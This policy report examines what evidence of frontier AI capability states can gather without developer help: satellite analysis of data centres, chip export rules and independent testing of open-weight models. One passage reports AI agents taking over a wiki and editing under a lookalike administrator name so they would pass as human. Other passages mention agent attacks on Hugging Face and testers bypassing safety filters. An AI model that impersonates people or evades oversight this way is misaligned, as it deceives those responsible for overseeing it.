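# Sources of AI capability evidence that states can obtain without developer cooperation

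## What a state must know to recognise an AI emergency

Capability evidence is information about what an AI model can do, as distinct from what its developer intends or promises. Governments want it for routine purposes such as writing regulations, but they would need it most in an AI emergency, when an AI system's capabilities or behaviour threaten grave harm soon enough to call for extraordinary state action. The few companies that build frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time), including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold most of this evidence. A government usually has to ask these companies what their models can do.

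How much an outsider can learn about a model without the developer's help depends on how the developer has released it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run, modify and test it for as long as they like. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and outsiders can use it only through their service. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that keep their models closed, and Meta and the research group EleutherAI as examples of organisations that publish their weights. An unreleased model exists inside a company, but the public cannot use it at all.

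### Why developers know more than anyone else

Kolt and colleagues described an "information deficit between industry and government". They gave the example of early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which contained nothing about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

States begin to know less than developers while a model is still in training. Developers track pretraining loss, which measures how well the model predicts text before later training teaches it to be a useful assistant. Researchers can use this figure to forecast how strong the model will be, so a company has an estimate of its next model's ability before anyone has used it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that "Labs rarely share this kind of data" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which made Anthropic's own curve public a few weeks after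 OpenAI had published one.

The developer then runs the first tests, and can run them on a version of the model that outsiders never get to use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for internal research. Customers get a version whose safeguards (training, filters and monitors) stop it from giving dangerous help. An outsider who gets a refusal therefore learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model can do.

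Finally, the company uses the model on its own projects. Anthropic's staff used a model called Mythos Preview before outsiders could. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as with no AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Anthropic itself notes that public benchmarks, the standard tests outsiders use to compare models, can't reveal this kind of effect. A released product also produces signals regardless of what its maker discloses, because users complain, researchers publish analyses, and journalists and rivals examine it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals.

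Even a state with full access to a developer's internal evidence would struggle to interpret it. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. It noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions made it weak evidence about overall risk. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times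 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

### With help, by compulsion, or with neither

Developer cooperation is help a developer chooses to give, such as early model access, disabled safeguards or internal test results. The US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British government counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do much of their work this way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the filters that screen for dangerous requests, and that government testers found ways around those filters, which the companies then closed. This improved safety, but the developer sets the terms of cooperation.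 Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers move faster.

Compelled access is access to models, records or staff that a developer must give by law. The developer can't choose whether to answer, but the answer still comes from its own records. California and New York, for example, require large developers to file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking those summaries. Officials also can't request the test results of a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Disclosures under securities law also depend on the developer's own account. In November 2026, Anthropic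 stated in its registration document for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, a line that Cotra (2026) picked up within days in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Investors and governments could read the statement, but it rested on Anthropic's own judgement.

The remaining option is for a state to gather evidence without the developer's cooperation and without compulsion. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is one body with the means to try, but few states could do it alone. Other parties hold useful evidence. A chipmaker knows who bought its processors, a cloud company knows who rents its machines, a utility knows how much power a site draws, customers know what they paid for, and the victim of an attack has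 the logs. A state that relies on these parties depends less on the developer but more on them, and they may not be neutral. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for example, all rent computers to AI developers and own stakes in some of them.

Some sources are hard to classify as independent or dependent on developer cooperation. A government tester who buys an ordinary subscription to a closed model is not receiving developer cooperation in the sense used here, although the developer could close the account. An employee who reports a danger against the company's wishes also counts as an independent source, even though the information comes from inside the company.

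### Four questions for any source

Some evidence shows only indirectly whether a dangerous capability exists. A large order of chips shows that the buyer has money and ambition, but the capability itself has to be inferred. How much inference a state can tolerate depends on what it needs to establish. Anthropic's acceleration threshold, as Cotra describes it, has two parts. The company's models must be improving, or look set to improve, twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution must plausibly be the cause. An outsider with good benchmark data might establish the pace, but would find the cause much harder to establish.

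Evidence of an AI capability may not show whose model has it. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They made some of their edits under what looked like an administrator's name, with one Latin letter swapped for a near-identical Cyrillic one, so anyone skimming the edit history would have thought a human had made them. The agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI seems to have known about the episode many months before the public did, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*.

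Evidence must arrive in time for a state to act on it, and even outsiders with privileged access can be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, a delay that is tolerable for a low risk but would be far too long for a high one.

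A state needs evidence that others can check, because extraordinary action has to withstand scrutiny from courts, legislatures and allies who were not present when it was decided. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Company statements often fall short of that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that developers do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, so auditors may have no definite claims to check.

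### A hypothetical company

Suppose an American company has a model that can automate most AI research. It has told nobody, and its staff are using the model to build the next one. This goes beyond what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, a science-communication group, AI was speeding researchers up but could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

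| Outsider | Would probably notice | Would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility or satellite analyst | A large site drawing a lot of power | What the computers are doing |
| Chipmaker | How many chips the company bought | Whether they serve customers or run research |
| Cloud company | How heavily the company uses rented machines | The purpose of the work |
| Tester of public models | What the last release can do | That a stronger model exists |
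| Customer | Better products, perhaps arriving sooner | Why they are better |
| NSA | Foreign spies or firms discussing the model | Most of what the company's staff say to each other |
| State laboratory | What its own experts can achieve | The company's unpublished methods |
| Employee | The model, and how the work has changed | Whether rival companies have the same |
| Victim, if an agent escapes | An intrusion | Possibly that an AI was behind it, and whose |

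Only the employee has direct evidence of the capability. The most informative signs are all internal: the share of computing that goes to internal models, how long those models run without a human steering them, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose these figures because outsiders can't measure them reliably. Someone counting chips might see nothing unusual. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

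A dramatic speed-up inside a company would also look modest from outside, as Cotra's arithmetic shows. Suppose the company's models start improving twice as fast. Their capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods scales with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which pushes Cotra's rough estimate to ten. On these assumptions, the public would see a tenfold speed-up of the researchers only as models that improve twice as fast, and only if the company keeps releasing them. The data from Anthropic fit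 this. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that data on its internal models were needed to rule this out.

Attribution is the easier part if the evidence is a run of surprisingly good releases, since the company puts its name on them. It is harder if the first sign is an intrusion into somebody's network. The outlook for timely detection is poor. Discussing a bill then before the US Congress, Kwon and Casper warned that a company could run a highly capable internal system undetected for years unless a whistleblower spoke up or the company released it. Delay also matters more here than elsewhere, because if AI progress doubles in pace, a state that is one month late misses as much progress as it would once have missed in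 two.

The employee's advantage ends when an official tries to check the story, because the official has only one person's word and the company holds the documents that would confirm it. But the outside evidence may only have to be good enough to justify a legal demand and to identify what to demand and from whom. After METR's heavily redacted report, Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. Anthropic, however, had given METR access and allowed it to publish its main conclusions. The hypothetical company has published nothing, so one of the outsiders in the table would have to prompt a subpoena.

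Specialists disagree about which outside sources of evidence a state should invest in. Some would watch chips and data centres, because nobody can train a frontier model without them and they are hard to hide. Others would test publicly available models and use the results to estimate what unreleased ones can do. Some favour intelligence collection and insider reports, while others favour laboratories where the state's own experts build and study models. Still others think only access inside the companies is enough. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether computing power still indicates how capable a model is, how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, and whether outsiders can interpret the evidence correctly in time to act on it.

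## The case for monitoring chips and data centres

Compute governance is the study of how governments can watch or steer AI through the hardware it runs on. Companies that train frontier models need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can make good ones. The chips fill very large buildings, which can draw as much power as a city. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and removing it takes rows of machinery, usually outdoors. A state can look for all of this without the developer's cooperation.

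Large AI data centres are hard to hide because of their size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes and typically costs around $30 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI sites, found that they take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Anyone who spots the land being cleared therefore has at least about a year's warning that somebody will have a great deal of computing power.

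Because advanced chips are scarce, outsiders can also estimate an upper limit on a rival's computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) used the number of chips each company makes and the performance of each chip to estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

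Monitoring chips and data centres provides evidence of capability only if computing power still indicates what a model can do. That is less certain now that Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders typically overestimated the compute behind its models.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate computing capacity from a photograph. The analysts first have to find the site, mostly through company announcements, news stories, other people's databases and social media posts. These sources give them a name but sometimes narrow the location only to a county. A *New York Times* story led them to Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it because they had already seen the same Amazon design in Indiana.

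From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. What gives it away is the combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building and an electrical substation nearby. The analysts count the cooling units, count the fans on each and measure the fans' width. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these figures into the amount of heat each unit can remove. They then work out the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers themselves:

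IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lights give off heat too.

The analysts' estimate of cooling capacity at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, can be checked against a permit. In a close-up of one building, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The permit gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each of the three finished buildings at 79 MW, or 237 MW in all. Since 79 MW is well under half of what the towers at that one building could cool, the permit supports the fan-counting formula more than the final power figure.

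Estimating the number of chips from the power involves more guesswork. If the analysts know which chips a building holds, they can divide its IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. Usually they don't know, so they infer the type from estimates of which chips the owner had recently acquired, assuming a three-month lag between sale and installation. For Omaha, they assume several generations of Google's own AI chips and estimate the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

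That total depends heavily on which chips the analysts assume are in each building. All three buildings have the same estimated power, but the first adds about 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, entirely because the analysts assume newer chips in the later buildings. An analyst who misjudged the chips by a generation or two could be off by more than a factor of two, even with a careful count of the fans.

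Epoch AI estimates a data centre's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. Its estimate for Omaha is $9.0 billion.

Dated images also show how a site developed over time. At Omaha, land clearing began in November 2021, and the analysts counted the first building as operational in April 2024, six months after its roof went on. They dated the start of the third building's operation to the end of June 2026, because an image from mid-May showed almost no work left. They also project 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, but this depends on two more buildings whose plots were still bare earth in the latest images.

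In theory, a cooling unit might handle twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. In the two cases where the analysts obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. In the other cases, they could compare the model's results only with less direct figures, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. These comparisons slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the analysts tuned the model to the reference figures, and its worst errors were larger before the tuning. They calculate, more cautiously, that any given power estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

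For an outsider, the most worrying errors come from misreading images. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the power of one building at 1.5 GW. They caught the mistake because the figure was absurdly high for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. The best protection is a second source. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates of the power per building, based on sources as varied as direct reports and cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

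### Checking what companies announce

A state can use satellite images to check what companies say about their data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* did this for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna Data Centers, said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and images from the day before support this. In April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase alone.

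The study's other case was xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35, and xAI began removing the extra ones after a public outcry. A satellite image from October showed 12. The study also estimated that a new substation had a capacity of about 150 MW, because it resembled one whose capacity the local utility had published. The estimate matched the utility's announcement.

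These successes came from checking known sites. The Federation of American Scientists was much less hopeful about finding unknown ones, because a data hall may look too generic to identify from orbit if nobody knows where to look. It found optical images better for tracking construction than use, since a finished site changes little on the outside. The images also cannot show chips or racks through a roof. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. The Federation's study accepted the point about chips but defended broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch's database, so the study's agreement with Epoch is not independent confirmation.

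Thermal imaging can help show whether a finished data centre is running, because chillers and substations warm up under load and satellites can detect the heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, which can show whether all or only part of a site is running, often days or weeks before the owner announces anything. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a method for future research to try. In SatVu's close-up example, a bitcoin mine in Texas, the heat showed which equipment was under load but not what the equipment was used for.

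### Records that other parties hold

Besides using images, a state can ask chipmakers, utilities and cloud companies for their records, though it has much stronger legal backing in some cases than in others.

| Source | Whose help the state needs | Legal position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Image seller, if the state has no satellites | Anyone may buy them |
| Building and air-quality permits | Local government | Builders must file in the US; online access varies by place |
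| Electricity supply | Utility or grid operator | Some publish large new loads |
| Chip sales at home | Chipmaker | Export law does not reach them |
| Chip exports | Exporter | US licence compulsory for many chips and destinations |
| Cloud customers | Cloud company | New US licence rule covers large customers based in China |
| Chip location | Chipmaker and chip owner | US bill pending |

Air-quality permits can help states estimate a data centre's peak power demand before its cooling equipment is installed. American data centres normally need these permits because their diesel generators pollute, and the applications give the number and size of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Owners often size their backup power to match the site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity indicates that demand. Epoch AI warns that this method is becoming less reliable, because the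 largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full load.

Analysts can use total chip sales to a company or country to check their estimates for individual sites. But Google designs its own chips, owns the data centres and trains the models, so a state can't bypass the developer by asking the chipmaker or the cloud company.

The state has legal power over exports. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026 by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The Federal Register text caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also check its own customers, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. An exporter can hardly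 meet these conditions without keeping the records that a government analyst would want.

Remote use of chips was long a gap in US export law. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that from January 2009 the US Commerce Department did not count cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country to rent chips that it could not legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November.

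Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips. Anyone exporting or transferring the chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives customers based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles at once. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is only about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count together towards the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers there if the exporter reports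 the transaction.

Suppliers now have a strong reason to ask data centres who their tenants are, and licence applications should give the government some of that information. But the rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027. Its remote-access limit also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it doesn't cover an American developer renting from an American cloud company, however much it rents.

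Chips that report their own location would help mainly against smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, company declarations and signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, though he has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring chips across sites, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that the tool could indicate which country the chips are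 in.

The bill had good prospects in early December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

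Even so, location data would come late and cover only some chips. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and applies it to chips that go to or move within foreign countries. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the bill provides for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips out beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

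The United States has aimed nearly all of this law at China. If the emergency is inside an American company, the US government has to rely on satellite images, permits, and whatever information the utility, chipmakers and cloud companies volunteer.

### What an outsider learned about Huawei

The method is especially useful abroad, where a state can't issue subpoenas. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

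The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In one zone, the roofs have only a few cooling units, and some have no visible units. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers, so buildings with so little cooling are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Excluding that zone left four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

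Cottier and Bye then asked which of the four buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured ghosts, which appear when something moves in the instant between a satellite's recordings of different colours. This evidence suggested that three buildings were in use. A local government notice gave a date of around 23 September for the fourth building's completion paperwork, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three more months for installing the servers.

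To estimate the site's chips, the analysts looked at what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They also scaled the power down because about 76% of the racks in the area were reportedly occupied. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, so together the chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The 910Cs would be about 11% of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March, which is plausible for a flagship site.

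The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate, and even at the top of the range Horinger would have only about an eighth of its capacity. A government could therefore rule out the possibility that Huawei had secretly built a site at Horinger to rival the biggest American ones. That conclusion should hold for a while, because only one new AI building was under construction there in August, and Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028.

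This estimate covers only the Horinger campus. The analysts searched for other large Chinese sites and found two that probably match or slightly exceed it. They relied on Chinese sources for the occupancy rate and on Huawei's disclosures for the chips' performance. The site probably serves many users, whom analysts cannot identify from overhead images.

### Hidden sites, smuggled chips and rented machines

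Epoch AI estimated that its public database of large data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, up from about 15% when it launched thirteen months earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Much of the remaining capacity is not secret. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and it started with the United States. A state that relied on this source alone would not know where about half of the world's AI chips are, though a government with its own satellites and full-time analysts would do better.

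Small sites are harder to monitor. Epoch's analysts admit that many data centres under 100 MW could together have a lot of computing power, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that these can sit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings. Even one site under 100 MW can now have a lot of computing power. The third building at Omaha draws 79 MW and has an estimated 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the leading data centres had in mid-2024. A developer can also train one model across several linked sites, though somewhat less efficiently. The November export rule counts linked sites together, which suggests that officials expect people to try this.

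Some large data centres are hard to assess from outside even though their owners are not trying to hide anything. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one building can house tens of thousands of the company's chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to disappear as chips pack more power into less space. But the published accuracy figures come from owners like Google and Amazon, which have no motive to disguise their cooling equipment. Those figures may not hold for a government with a covert programme, which would have a motive and could use the methodology to learn what to disguise.

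Smuggling can also distort estimates of a data centre's computing capacity. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research centre, cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smuggled chips need as much power and cooling as legal ones, so an analyst could still detect the building but would misjudge which chips it holds. Epoch's figures imply about half an H100-equivalent for each kilowatt of IT power at Horinger, and about 1.4 in Omaha's newest building. If Huawei had filled its Horinger halls with the latest Western chips, smuggled in, an estimate of computing capacity based on the roof would be too low by a factor of about three.

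Counting the data centres in a country misses the computing power its companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), a Russian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which predates the November rule, researchers had a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but no cloud provider was known to tell the public or the US government how much China rents from it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to check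 who their customers are. The November rule may supply some of this information, if providers apply for licences rather than drop the customers or split them into smaller accounts.

Renting also makes it harder to tell which data centres American developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the parties often keep secret which developer uses which building. Epoch's analysts mark their identification of Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site as "speculative", even though Google owns the chips there.

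None of these sources can show what the chips are doing. Training a model and running it for customers both keep chips busy and hot, and the two have grown more alike because modern training includes long stretches in which the model produces answers and a program grades them. The cloud company may know more than a satellite analyst from the size and configuration of what a customer rents, but it has promised the customer confidentiality.

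For a state that fears an emergency, a chip count is mainly useful for narrowing the list of suspects, since few organisations have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. But a count would not detect the change that would matter most. The secretive company imagined earlier could move half its chips from serving customers to running its research model in a single night, without any change in the speed of its cooling fans.

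## The case for testing models that anyone can obtain

A chip count can show that a company has the means to train a strong model, but somebody has to run the model to learn what it can do. Officials can run an open-weight model on their own computers without asking anyone. The developer can't see their test questions, and it can't withdraw or alter their copy.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so much of this work has consisted of American and British officials testing Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted five CAISI reports on such models between January 2025 and August 2026. The US government has reasons to test them even when it expects no emergency. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the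 American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test in enough detail to follow step by step. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. They avoided Z.ai's own service and other companies' hosted versions because these can give different results, especially in tests of safeguards.

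CAISI also had to choose which version of the model to test. Developers can store a model's weights at full precision or in a compressed form that is cheaper to run but may be slightly less accurate. CAISI ran the compressed form because Z.ai seemed to be serving that form to its own users, and otherwise followed Z.ai's recommended settings.

A low score might mean that the model is weak or that the testers installed it badly. To rule out a bad installation, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and one of competition mathematics (AIME 2026), and got matching results. The check relied on scores that Z.ai had chosen to publish, but Z.ai didn't have to do anything for CAISI. On CAISI's maths tests, the model also scored 5–10% higher when the testers asked for answers in a format recommended in Z.ai's published notes.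 If a developer published only the weights, a state would have to work out details like this itself.

The testers could then measure things that Z.ai had not reported, such as the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable of cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Its overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses CAISI, released the assessment on 17 July, a month after the model came out.

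### Public questions and private ones

The table gives some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in per cent.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
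| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond scores would think the two models were equally capable.

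One explanation is that GPQA's questions are public, so GLM-5.2 may have been trained on them. Developers also have an incentive to tune their models for tests whose scores customers compare. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published the tasks. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding capability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

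GLM-5.2 scored well under half of Mythos Preview's figure on ExploitBench, which is also public, so a test being public can't be the whole explanation. ExploitBench and PortBench both require long practical work, whereas GPQA is a multiple-choice exam. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems from a maths tournament, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored only 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, another test of hacking. A state therefore needs tests that are hard and practical as well as private.

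NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A state cares about accuracy on the larger population, and a model that has memorised the answers does well only on the fixed set. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced a programme that will grade models on exclusive data.

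However, private tests are harder to use as evidence. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so an ally or a court would have to trust CAISI on one of its most important results. Outsiders may also see fewer results, since the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing capability reports on leading models (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

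### Putting many tests on one scale

A table of scores doesn't show how far one model is ahead of another overall, and models released a year apart have often taken different tests. CAISI addresses both problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI uses a version of the method for its own index of AI capability, and explains that it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. If some students took both exams, their marks show how much harder one exam was, so everyone's marks can be put on the same scale.

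The method gives each model an ability, *a*, and each task a difficulty, *d*. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On the scale that CAISI uses in its charts:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 1000. A model with an ability of 1000 has an even chance of success, because the exponent is zero and 1/(1 + 1) is one half. A model with an ability of 1400 is 400 points above the task, so the exponent is −1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. A model with an ability of 600 has a chance of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by ten.

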